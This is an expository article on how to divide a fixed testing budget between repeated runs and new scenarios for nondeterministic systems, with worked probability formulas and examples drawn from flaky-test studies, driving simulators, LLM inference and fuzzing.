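# Splitting a fixed testing budget between repeated runs and more scenarios

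## Runs, scenarios and the budget that pays for both

Many systems can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, even though neither the test nor the system has changed. A web service, a simulated car or an agent built on a language model can all behave this way. Much of software testing is based on the assumption that a test always gives the same result on the same program. Testers of systems that break this assumption have to decide how many times to run each test, and with a fixed budget, each repeated run leaves one fewer run for a different test.

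Suppose a tester has a budget of 1,000 runs. She can try 1,000 situations once each, or 100 situations ten times each. The first option covers more situations, but one run will probably miss a failure that occurs one time in ten. Running each situation ten times makes her much more likely to catch such a failure, but she can test only a tenth as many situations. Which split is better depends on what she wants to learn, how much time or money each new situation takes to prepare, and how much the situations differ.

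A scenario is a test situation, specified by the inputs, starting state and conditions that the tester gives the system. The word is narrower in driving simulation. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the way a traffic scene develops over time. A run is one execution of one scenario, and the test oracle is the rule, program or judge that decides whether the run passes or fails. A scenario's failure probability, p, is the chance that a single run of it fails. Software engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on repeated runs of unchanged code. A failing scenario is one that has failed at least once, and it counts once however often it fails.

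The budget B is the total cost that the tester can afford. It pays for n distinct scenarios with k runs each; k is the number of repeats and includes the first run, so k = 1 means no repetition. It also pays for preparation, since someone has to write the scenario, build its starting state and work out what a failure would look like. This set-up cost, s, arises once per scenario and not again for its repeats. With the price of one run as the unit,

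B = n(s + k).

The 1,000 runs above correspond to s = 0, where going from one run per scenario to ten reduces the number of scenarios by nine tenths. If preparing a scenario costs as much as nine runs (s = 9), the same budget buys 100 scenarios at k = 1 and 52 at k = 10, a reduction of only about half. At s = 99, it buys ten scenarios run once or nine run ten times. The equation assumes that all scenarios cost the same and receive the same number of runs, but a tester who watches the results as they come in can give some scenarios more runs than others.

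*Effects of an Economic Approach for Test Case Selection and Reduction* (2018), by Bach, Pannemans and Schwedes, describes a testing budget that the German software company SAP introduced for its database HANA in August 2017. Each component of the database received a fixed allowance of test time for every code change. The component's team chose which tests to run within it, and teams could transfer time to one another. By December the allowance had grown for 18 components and shrunk for 27. The paper estimates that SAP saved about 105 years of execution time, while the smaller selection missed 3.2 failures a week that a daily run of the full set then caught. This is a saving of 1.83 years of machine time for each failure found late, a figure the paper calls an approximation. The teams were choosing among tests, not between tests and repeats, but their experience is still relevant to the cost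 equation. The budget was a quarter of the earlier runtime, yet actual runtime only halved, because compiling, installing the database and setting up the tests still took time. The tester therefore has to subtract costs that arise once for a whole batch from B before dividing the rest.

### Why one scenario gives different outcomes

Whether a system is deterministic depends on how much of it the observer specifies. Groce and Holmes point out in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python* that, in practice, people call a system deterministic when its observable behaviour repeats, given some limited description of its state and inputs. Anything outside that description can vary from run to run, so a scenario's failure probability can depend on how fully the tester has described it.

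In ordinary software the missing detail is mostly timing. Luo, Hariri and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), examined repairs of flaky tests in 51 open-source projects and could assign a cause to 161 of them. In 74 of these, the test started an operation and failed to wait properly for its result. One test for the database HBase, for example, started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online, so it passed or failed depending on how quickly the server responded. Another 32 repairs involved some other interaction between threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. The proportions look similar in Rust, a newer language. *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025) attributes the flakiness of 18 of 53 repaired tests to waiting and of 13 to concurrency.

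Outside services add variation that the tester may not see. Luo and colleagues classified ten of the repairs they studied as fixes for network problems, and some developers who responded to *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) complained of undocumented changes to remote interfaces their tests relied on.

Random number generation is a minor cause of flaky tests in general software (four of the 161 repairs) and the leading one in machine learning. Dutta, Shi and colleagues traced 45 of 75 bug reports and repairs to algorithms that are random by design in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020). One of their example tests trains a program to play a simple game and requires an average score above 20. The training involves random moves, so the score varies and sometimes falls short.

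Driving simulators often run on game engines, whose physics component advances the simulated world in small time steps. Many engines set the length of the next step from the time the previous frame took to draw, so a busy computer calculates the same collision with different steps. The order in which threads execute can also change between runs. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding, a commonly suspected cause, does not create variation by itself, because a rounding error repeats exactly as long as the hardware, the program and the order of operations stay the same. In the simulator CARLA, they found that paths deviated from their average by up to 59 cm across nominally identical runs.

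A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Its answers can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which makes it choose the most probable token instead of drawing one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects the rounding. When the engineers switched to routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

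Different texts can still get the same verdict, however. The answers in that experiment, short biographies of the physicist Richard Feynman, were identical for their first 102 tokens, then gave his birthplace as either "Queens, New York" or "New York City". A test oracle that checks his year of birth would have passed all of them. Agents take many steps in sequence, so two runs have more points where they can diverge in ways that affect the outcome.

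### What a seed does to the choice

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. If everything else stays the same, the same seed produces the same run. In most programs other things can vary too, but engineers can build a system that controls them all. FoundationDB's developers test their database, which spreads its data over many machines, in a simulator that controls the network, the disks, the clock and the random numbers. According to *Simulation and Testing*, the project runs tens of thousands of simulations every night. Willison (2024) quotes someone from inside the project as saying that once a simulation had exposed a bug, the developers could rerun it with the same seed as often as they liked and watch the same events occur in the same order.

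In a system like this, a repeat with the old seed helps with debugging but gives no new information about whether the scenario can fail, because its outcome is already known. A repeat with a new seed is a new test input. The outcome of a run is a function f(x, r, u), where x is the scenario, r is the seed and u is whatever the tester does not control. If u is empty, each pair of scenario and seed either always fails or never does, and the failure probability of x is the share of seeds under which it fails. Calling a run with a new seed "another repeat" or "another scenario" is then only a choice of label.

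The tester still has to choose between new seeds and new scenarios. A new seed uses one run of the budget, whereas a new scenario uses the equivalent of s + 1 runs. But two seeds of one scenario will usually have more in common than two scenarios, so the second seed tends to reveal less.

Permanently fixing one seed makes a test repeatable and is a popular cure for flakiness. Dutta and colleagues warn against relying on it, since a single seed can leave a bug undetected and a later change to the program can still alter the result. Their tool FLASH instead runs a test under many seeds, stops when the collected values appear to have settled into a stable distribution, and reports the seeds that led to failure. On 20 projects, it found 11 previously unreported flaky tests. Testers can also easily overestimate their control over seeds. The review *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and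 Responses* (2022) notes that an unfixed seed in either the test or the code under test may cause flakiness, and a Python program that uses several numerical libraries may have a separate random number generator in each.

### The chance of seeing a failure in k runs

Take a scenario with failure probability p and run it k times. One run passes with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all k pass with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the tester sees at least one failure, so

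chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Runs of the scenario (k) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 96% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 5 runs of a scenario that fails with probability p = 0.5 on each run, 29 runs if p = 0.1, and 299 if p = 0.01. Ten runs are therefore twice as many as the first scenario needs and far too few for the last. For small p, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p, so a failure that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many runs.

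The formula assumes that runs are independent. When they aren't, ten runs can provide little more information than one. For example, some tests fail only when a certain other test has run before them (19 of the 161 repairs that Luo and colleagues classified were of this kind), and rerunning the suite in the same order will give the same result each time. Similarly, a server that is overloaded for an hour affects every run in that hour.

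The tester also does not know p. She can only estimate it by running the scenario repeatedly and counting the results, and a short series can make the estimate too high or too low. Groce and Holmes describe tests that failed so regularly that they did not suspect flakiness until hundreds of runs showed that the tests could occasionally pass.

### Three purposes

The value of repeating a run depends on how the result will be used. For example, a test might run ten scenarios ten times each, with one scenario failing every time and the other nine never failing.

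If a tester is looking for failing scenarios and one fails ten times in ten runs, the last nine runs add nothing to her count. For this purpose, a repeat is useful only if the scenario has passed every earlier run but might still fail.

If she wants to estimate the average failure rate, she can use all 100 runs, which gives 10%. But that estimate comes from only ten scenarios, and a different ten might have included no bad ones, or three. Running the same ten more times would not reduce that uncertainty. Repeats improve an estimate when results vary between runs of the same scenario, but do little when the variation is between scenarios.

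Confirmation reruns a scenario that has already failed, to see whether it fails again or whether a repair worked. Here n = 1, so only k remains to be chosen. Luo and colleagues reported in 2014 that Google reran a failing test ten times on the same code and labeled it "flaky" if any rerun passed. A test that fails with probability p = 0.9 will fail all ten reruns about 35% of the time, and would then be mistaken for a steady failure. Similarly, if a scenario used to fail one time in ten and the repair did nothing, ten clean runs will still occur about 35% of the time.

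### A running example

Comparing splits numerically requires an assumption about how failure probabilities vary across scenarios. Suppose they follow a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8, and that the budget is 1,000 runs and set-up uses none of it. These figures are invented for illustration.

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a quantity between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and its density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The mean is a/(a + b), which for Beta(0.2, 1.8) is 0.2/2 = 0.1, so a run of a randomly chosen scenario fails one time in ten. The sum a + b determines how similar the scenarios are. If it is large, nearly all of them have a failure probability close to the mean. Smaller sums make them cluster towards the ends of the range, with most near 0 and a few well above the mean. For example, 46% of scenarios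 have a failure probability below 0.01 under Beta(0.2, 1.8), compared with fewer than 2% under Beta(2, 18), which also has a mean of 0.1.

The typical scenario in the example is therefore quite safe. Half of the scenarios fail less than about 1.4% of the time, and 29% fail less than once in a thousand runs. But the 27% with a failure probability above 0.1 produce 88% of all failing runs. The 5% that fail more often than they pass produce about a third of all failing runs.

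Both of the tester's splits yield 100 failing runs on average, since each consists of 1,000 runs with a mean failure probability of 0.1. If the tester runs 1,000 scenarios once each, every failure comes from a different scenario, but if the tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each, many of the failures come from the same few scenarios.

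## How many failing scenarios a given split can be expected to find

Many testers already make it a rule to run a different test rather than repeat the same one. James Bach, who teaches software testing (and is not the Bach of the SAP study), defends a version of this rule in Satisfice's *Reasons to Repeat Tests*. He compares a software product to a minefield. Walking the same path repeatedly is a good way to avoid mines, so a tester who wants to find them should step where nobody has stepped before. Bach took the idea from a talk by Brian Marick.

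Any set of tests is a tiny sample of what could happen to a product in use, and a larger, more varied sample will usually reveal more. In another essay for Satisfice, Bach argues that, all other things being equal, new tests always provide new information while old ones only sometimes do.

Often they aren't, and Bach himself calls the argument too simplistic. In 1997 he began collecting reasons to repeat a test, and by late 2004 he had ten. Several have little to do with chance. For example, the program may have changed since the last run, or a contract may require the same test. Four others affect how to split a budget. A bug may be intermittent, so that one correct run can miss it. Old tests may take much less effort than new ones. The existing tests may be the only ones worth running, though Bach thinks testers seldom have good reason to believe this. Finally, the problem that an old test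 could catch may matter more than anything a new test would find.

An intermittent bug makes a scenario fail on only some runs, so a scenario that passes once may still fail if it is run again. Repeating it has some value, but the tester has to compare a second run of that scenario with a first run of another.

### An upper limit on what repeats can find

A scenario's first failure comes on run j with probability p(1 − p)^(j−1), so the chance of at least one failure in k independent runs can also be written as a sum:

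1 − (1 − p)^k = p + p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² + … + p(1 − p)^(k−1).

None of the k terms on the right is larger than p, so the chance of at least one failure is at most kp. For any p above zero, ten runs are therefore less than ten times as likely as one run to expose a scenario. The limit of kp also holds when the runs depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances.

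Now suppose that the tester draws scenarios at random from one large pool whose average failure probability is μ. Write D(k) for the chance that a randomly drawn scenario fails at least once in k runs. Averaging the inequality over the pool gives D(k) ≤ kμ. If preparation costs nothing, the budget buys B/k scenarios, and the expected number of failing scenarios is

(B/k) × D(k) ≤ (B/k) × kμ = Bμ.

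Running each scenario once finds exactly Bμ failing scenarios in expectation, and no other split does better, however the failure probabilities vary within the pool. Giving some scenarios more runs than others, by a plan fixed in advance, doesn't help either. A scenario run k times adds at most kμ to the expected number found, and the runs still add up to B, so the total is at most Bμ.

The proof assumes that preparing new scenarios uses none of the budget, that the pool doesn't run out, and that a new scenario is as likely to fail as the old ones were before anyone ran them. A real tester may not be able to make these assumptions.

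### What a pass reveals about a scenario

The tester reaches the same conclusion if she asks, before each run, which scenario is most likely to give a failure she has not yet counted. In the running example, a new scenario fails with probability 0.1. A scenario that has already passed is more likely to be one of the safer ones, so she should put its probability of failing on the next run below 0.1.

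With a Beta distribution the update is simple: each pass adds 1 to b and each failure adds 1 to a. After m passes and no failures, Beta(0.2, 1.8) has become Beta(0.2, 1.8 + m), and the chance that the next run fails is

0.2 / (2 + m).

The probability that a scenario fails on its next run is 0.2/3 = 0.067 after one pass, 0.2/7 = 0.029 after five and 0.2/12 = 0.017 after ten. Running a new scenario is therefore 3.5 times as likely to find a failure as rerunning one that has passed five times. The probability falls because each pass is evidence that the scenario has a low failure rate, not because the scenario has become safer.

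If a scenario fails on its first run, its expected failure probability rises to 1.2/3 = 0.4. Running it again cannot increase the number of failing scenarios found, because it has already been counted.

Repeated runs thus find fewer failing scenarios than the same number of runs on new scenarios, because some go to scenarios that have already failed and the rest go to scenarios whose passes make them look safer than a new one. If every scenario had the same failure probability of 0.1, only the first problem would remain, because a pass would not make a scenario look safer. One hundred scenarios with ten runs each would then yield 65 failing scenarios on average. In the running example, where scenarios differ widely, the same split yields 34.

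To get that figure, multiply the chances of successive passes. The first run passes with probability 1 − 0.2/2, the second (given one pass) with probability 1 − 0.2/3, and so on. For five runs,

0.9 × 0.9333 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.9667 = 0.7405,

so D(5) = 1 − 0.7405 = 0.2595. Two hundred scenarios with five runs each yield 200 × 0.2595 = 51.9 failing ones. Five more factors bring the product down to 0.6599, which gives D(10) = 0.3401 and 34.0 failing scenarios out of 100. The table below does the same for other values of k, first with free preparation and then with a set-up cost of ten runs per scenario. It keeps fractions of a scenario so that rounding doesn't disturb the comparison.

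| Runs per scenario (k) | Chance that a scenario fails at least once, D(k) | Scenarios, s = 0 | Failing scenarios, s = 0 | Scenarios, s = 10 | Failing scenarios, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1,000 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 16.0% | 500 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 200 | 51.9 | 66.7 | 17.3 |
| 7 | 29.9% | 142.9 | 42.7 | 58.8 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 34.0% | 100 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 17.0 |
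| 20 | 41.8% | 50 | 20.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |

These are averages, and results from single tests will vary around them. The standard deviation is about 9.5 failing scenarios at k = 1 and 4.7 at k = 10, so if preparing scenarios uses none of the budget, chance will almost never reverse the order of those two splits.

The split that finds the most failing scenarios doesn't establish that the scenarios that passed are safe. After 1,000 single runs, about 900 scenarios have passed, and running those again would expose roughly 60 more failing scenarios. The tester with free preparation should still prefer to run 900 fresh scenarios, which would expose 90.

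### When preparation has a price

If setting up a scenario uses as much of the budget as ten runs, a scenario that the tester runs once uses 11 units. The budget then covers only 91 scenarios, and the tester can expect to find about nine failing ones. Running each scenario five times uses 15 units per scenario, about a third more, but makes the tester more than two and a half times as likely to see a failure in it. The expected number of failing scenarios found rises to 17.3. It peaks at 17.6 near seven runs per scenario and falls to 17.0 at ten.

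A tester can find the best k without filling in a table by comparing the gain from the next run with the average gain per unit of budget so far. Another run of the same scenario uses one unit and adds D(k + 1) − D(k) to the scenario's chance of being caught. The average so far is D(k)/(s + k). At k = 6, the next run adds 0.0180 and the average is 0.2806/16 = 0.0175, so a seventh run is worthwhile. An eighth would add 0.0156, less than the new average of 0.0176, so the tester does better to prepare a new scenario.

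Any k from 5 to 10 comes within 4% of the best result, so a tester who knows her set-up cost only roughly will lose little by guessing k. But if she runs each scenario only once, she will miss almost half of the failing scenarios she could have found here.

Two runs per scenario beat one when 0.16/(s + 2) is greater than 0.1/(s + 1), which happens once s, the set-up for each scenario, uses more of the budget than two thirds of a run. If set-up uses as much as 100 runs, the best k is about 29. The budget then covers fewer than eight scenarios and finds 3.5 failing ones on average, compared with one at k = 1. These figures are specific to the running example, but comparing the next run's gain with the average return works for any pool.

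Bach's "inexpensive" exception expresses this calculation in words. It applies to handwritten tests and to simulations that need a carefully built starting state, but it hardly applies to scenarios that a program can generate by the thousand.

### Small pools and suspected scenarios

A tester with only 100 scenarios and 1,000 runs available can follow the single-run rule for just the first 100 runs. That round finds about ten failing scenarios, and the remaining 900 runs can only be repeats. Ten rounds bring the total to 34. If she drops each scenario as soon as it fails, ten rounds take about 782 runs instead of 1,000, which leaves enough for roughly three more rounds. Bach describes this situation under "enough". The usual remedy is to write more scenarios, so a pool is often small only because of the work needed to set up new ones.

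Testers also choose some scenarios because they think them dangerous. Suppose engineers pick a handful they suspect will fail, and past experience with such picks suggests that their failure probabilities follow a Beta(0.6, 1.4) distribution, with a mean of 0.3. After m passes, the chance of a failure on the next run is 0.6/(2 + m). This chance falls from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.12 over the first three passes, and after the fourth it reaches 0.1, the same as for a fresh scenario from the general pool. It therefore makes sense to run each suspected scenario up to four times before moving on to a fresh one.

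The more evidence there is behind a suspicion, the longer the tester should keep rerunning a scenario that passes. If the engineers had good evidence that nearly all such scenarios fail about 30% of the time, expressed for example as a Beta(6, 14) prior, it would take 40 passes without a failure to bring the estimate down to 0.1. In both cases, repeating runs is worthwhile only because suspected scenarios are scarce. If the tester can produce as many of them as she likes, they form a new pool with a mean failure rate of 0.3, and running each one once is again the best split.

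Testers can weight each failure by how much it would matter, as well as estimating how likely it is. A scenario that has passed five times fails on the next run with probability 0.029, but if its failure would matter ten times as much as an ordinary one, its weighted value is 0.29, compared with 0.1 for a fresh scenario. Bach warns against confusing the importance of a problem with the importance of a test, since a different test may be better at catching the same problem.

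### Similar scenarios and shared faults

So far each failing scenario has counted as one discovery. Suppose the 1,000 scenarios are 100 sets of ten near-copies, and the members of each set share one failure probability. One run each still finds 100 failing scenarios on average, because resemblance between scenarios doesn't change the expected number of failures. But the expected number of sets in which anything fails is 100 × D(10) = 34. The tester would get the same expected number by running one member of each set ten times.

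If preparing scenarios uses none of the budget, the only harm near-copies do is to inflate the count. But if preparing a scenario uses as much of the budget as ten runs, preparing all ten members of a set and running each once uses the equivalent of 110 runs, whereas preparing one member and running it ten times uses 20. Resemblance therefore favours repeats, because a new scenario needs the full set-up but reveals little more than another run of the old one.

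Shared faults have a similar effect on the count, even among scenarios that look different. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) analysed records of 10,000 full test suite runs for each of 24 Java projects and grouped flaky tests that tended to fail in the same runs. Of 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to a group, and the average group had 13.5 members, which gives roughly 45 groups and 200 ungrouped tests. Using the error messages, the researchers most often traced the groups to network trouble and unstable external dependencies. They acknowledge that tests can also fail together by coincidence. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) identified 127 reports of flaky behaviour in SAP's HANA database that each involved more than one test.

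The gap can be far wider in fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) traced crashes in cxxfilt, a small utility, to the code changes that fixed them. The fuzzer classed 57,044 crashing inputs as distinct, but nearly all came from nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and another for two. Grouping the crashes by the last three function calls before each one reduced the count to 595, still 66 times too high. About 16% of those groups mixed crashes from different bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have thrown away the only evidence of a rare bug.

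Single runs are still the right choice for finding faults when preparation is free and the tester draws scenarios independently. Consider one fault, and let r be the chance that a run of a given scenario reveals it, with an average of q over the pool. The chance that k runs of a randomly drawn scenario all miss the fault is the average of (1 − r)^k, which is at least (1 − q)^k because the function curves upwards. Over B/k scenarios, the chance of missing the fault is then at least (1 − q)^B, which is the chance with single runs.

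The difference depends on how concentrated the fault is. Suppose it affects one scenario in 100 and makes that scenario fail half the time, so that q = 0.005. A thousand single runs reveal it with probability 99.3%. A hundred scenarios with ten runs each reveal it with probability 63%, because the sample often contains no affected scenario. If the fault instead makes every scenario fail in one run out of 200, both splits reveal it with probability 99.3%. Some of the network faults in Parry and colleagues' groups may be close to this second case, where repeating a scenario is as good as running a new one.

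If we count faults instead of failing scenarios, rerunning a scenario that has already failed is also of some use, because it can fail for more than one reason. The inequality for failing scenarios leaves this out.

### Estimating the chance of something new

In the running example, the number of failing scenarios grows in proportion to the number of scenarios tried, but the number of distinct faults found grows more slowly. Suppose the most common fault causes a failure in one run out of 20, the next in one out of 40, the next in one out of 80, and so on without end. Together they cause failures in one run out of ten, as before. A tester who runs 1,000 new scenarios once each might trace her 100 failures to seven faults, which occurred 50, 25, 13, 6, 3, 2 and 1 times.

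How likely is the next run to reveal an eighth? Take any one of the 1,000 runs, set it aside and look at the others. The run shows a fault that the others don't if that fault appears exactly once in the whole record. If f₁ faults appear exactly once in n runs, the share of such runs is f₁/n. The next run comes from the same pool as the earlier ones, so this share is also an estimate of its chance of showing something new:

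chance of a new fault ≈ f₁ / n.

Here f₁ = 1, and the estimate is 1/1,000. If the seven faults are the seven most common, the true value is 1/1,280. The next run will fail with probability 0.1, but almost every such failure will come from a fault already found.

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed to break the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought it into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In *STADS*, a generated input corresponds to an animal in the survey, and the input's path through the program corresponds to the animal's species.

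Böhme illustrated the method by fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files, for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 447/63,600,000, or about one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. The fuzzer's ordinary display would have given the opposite impression, because it shows the time since the last new path, which depends heavily on luck. That time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark.

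No input crashed the library during that week. Since a crash would have counted as a new kind of behaviour, the Good–Turing figure is also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input will crash the library. The true chance is often well below this bound, because most new paths are harmless.

A tester who repeats scenarios has to adapt the count, because another run of an old scenario is not a draw from the same source as a run of a new one. She can treat each scenario, including all its runs, as one unit and ask how likely the next scenario is to show a new fault. But one scenario may reveal several new faults at once, which makes f₁/n too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in fuzzing, where a single input can reach many new pieces of code together. In the paper's illustration, four pieces of code have appeared exactly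 once after 99 inputs, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input takes a long, rarely used route, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one such piece of code. In the illustration, this gives 3 out of 100. In tests on eight programs, the median error of their improved estimator was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who repeats runs can likewise count the scenarios that revealed at least one fault seen in no other scenario, and divide by n.

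Both estimators assume that the tester keeps sampling in the same way. Many fuzzers instead keep inputs that reached new code and generate later inputs from them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of triggering a particular error then rises as the campaign goes on. In his earlier experiments on six programs, Böhme had found the estimates reasonably accurate even with such a fuzzer. A tester who steers towards promising scenarios should still treat a low Good–Turing estimate with some caution, because it describes only the sampling done so far.

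### Diminishing returns in fuzzing

Fuzzers take the k = 1 design about as far as it can go, since a new input takes almost no effort to generate. This makes them useful for seeing how quickly the benefit of more variety shrinks. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports on more than four years' worth of processor time from campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs. Each doubling of inputs per minute added roughly the same number of new bugs, or fewer. A tester may need twice as many machines to find one more bug in the same time, and may need to double them again to find another.

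Finding known bugs faster takes far fewer extra machines than finding new ones. In one set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, a single machine took five hours and 40 minutes to reach a certain number of finds, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. The 512-machine time is hypothetical. Böhme and Falk calculated it by scaling down the recorded times, assuming that machines share their discoveries instantly, so real machines would do worse.

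Their explanation starts from the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs, applied to each bug separately. If bug i appears in a fraction pᵢ of all inputs, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum over all bugs of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n.

In the example with faults at rates of 1/20, 1/40, 1/80 and so on, this sum is about 7 after 1,000 runs, 8 after 2,000 and 9 after 4,000. After n runs, the tester has found nearly all the faults that are much more common than one in n and almost none that are much rarer. Doubling n halves that threshold rate, so the tester can expect to find about one more fault.

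The pattern depends on how the rates are spread. If ten faults each caused a failure in one run out of 100, the overall failure rate would again be about one in ten, but the tester could expect to find 6.3 of them in 100 runs and 9.8 in 400, leaving almost nothing to find after that. Böhme and Falk infer from the shape of their results that real bugs are spread more like the first example, with a few very common ones and a great many rare ones. They present this as an empirical regularity, not a proof, and it may not hold beyond the programs they fuzzed.

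A falling rate of new faults is a reason to stop testing or to change the pool of scenarios, but not in itself a reason to go back to old ones. If preparing a new scenario uses none of the budget and scenarios are drawn independently, repeats are never better than fresh scenarios at finding a fault, however rare it is. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) describes a stopping rule that ends a campaign when the fuzzer reaches fewer than, say, ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. Security researchers who responded to Böhme and Falk preferred to change the pool. They argued that a fuzzer with a better way of generating inputs can reach the same code with a fraction of the computing power, because a bug that is rare among one fuzzer's inputs may be common among another's.

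## Splitting the budget to estimate an average failure rate

To measure how often a system fails, a tester estimates μ, the average failure probability over the whole pool of scenarios. The obvious estimate is the share of runs that failed. In the running example, this estimate averages 0.1 under every split, but the split determines how far the estimate from a single test is likely to be from 0.1.

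### Two sources of error

Part of the error comes from which scenarios she happens to draw, and part from how their runs happen to turn out. Repeats reduce only the second part.

Take a scenario with failure probability p, and count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. A single run then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of k independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/k. The average of p(1 − p) over the pool is the within-scenario variance, so chance in the runs contributes within/k. The scenarios' own failure probabilities also differ, and their variance is the between-scenario variance. Since the chance error in the runs averages zero whatever p is, the two contributions add up to between + within/k. Averaging over n independently drawn scenarios divides this by n:

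variance of the estimate = between/n + within/(nk).

The between and within variances add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of one run of a randomly chosen scenario. In the running example this total is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. When failure rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the between-scenario variance is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), which here is 0.09/3 = 0.03. The remaining 0.06 is within-scenario variance.

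If preparing scenarios uses none of the budget, nk equals B. The within term is then within/B for every split, while the between term is k × between/B, which grows with k. One run per scenario therefore gives the most precise estimate. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 0.0095 at k = 1, 0.0145 at k = 5 and 0.019 at k = 10. With ten runs per scenario, it would take 400 scenarios and 4,000 runs to match the precision of 1,000 single runs.

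*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) contains the same derivation for coding agents. Its scenarios are rewritten versions of a task that keep the task's meaning, and the best use of a fixed number of runs is to test a new version in each run.

The formula assumes that scenarios are independent draws. Near-copies break this assumption and do more harm here than in a count of failing scenarios. If the 1,000 scenarios are 100 sets of ten copies, each set with one shared failure probability, running each scenario once gives a standard error of 0.019, the same as running 100 scenarios ten times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

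### The best number of repeats when preparation has a price

Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem with set-up costs. A survey team first selects villages or city districts, then interviews several households in each. Travelling to a village and listing its households is a one-time cost, like preparing a scenario, and each interview adds a cost, like each run. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, take the solution from a 1977 textbook by William Cochran.

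To derive it for testing, replace n with B/(s + k) in the variance formula and multiply out:

variance = [s × between + within + k × between + (s/k) × within] / B.

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, but their product stays the same, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting k × between equal to (s/k) × within gives

best k = √(s × within / between).

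The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a tester whose budget doubles should prepare twice as many scenarios and keep the number of repeats per scenario the same.

In the running example with s = 10, the best k is √(10 × 0.06/0.03) = √20, or about 4.5.

| Runs per scenario (k) | Standard error, s = 0 | Scenarios, s = 10 | Standard error, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 | 90.9 | 0.0315 |
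| 2 | 0.0110 | 83.3 | 0.0268 |
| 4 | 0.0134 | 71.4 | 0.0251 |
| 5 | 0.0145 | 66.7 | 0.0251 |
| 7 | 0.0164 | 58.8 | 0.0256 |
| 10 | 0.0190 | 50.0 | 0.0268 |
| 20 | 0.0257 | 33.3 | 0.0315 |

When the set-up cost s is 10, the best number of runs per scenario, k, is four or five for estimating the average failure rate, and any k from 2 to 10 keeps the standard error within 7% of its minimum. For finding failing scenarios, the best k is about seven. A tester with both aims can choose five, which finds nearly as many failing scenarios as seven. The gap between the two best values widens as s grows, and at s = 100 they are about 14 for estimation and 29 for discovery.

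The ratio of within to between is easier to discuss through the intraclass correlation, written ρ:

ρ = between / (between + within).

ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. In the running example it is 0.03/0.09 = 1/3. If ρ = 1, each scenario either always fails or never does, so a repeat adds no information. If ρ = 0, all scenarios have the same failure probability, so a repeat is as informative as a new scenario. In terms of ρ, the best k is √(s(1 − ρ)/ρ).

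Under the Beta(2, 18) distribution, scenarios are much more alike, so ρ is 1/21 and the best k at s = 10 rises from about 4.5 to 14. Household surveys are often closer to this case. Aliaga and Ren found an average ρ of 0.047 for contraceptive use among married women across eight countries. An additional district cost 10 to 52 times as much as an additional interview, and the best number of interviews per district ranged from 13 to 47.

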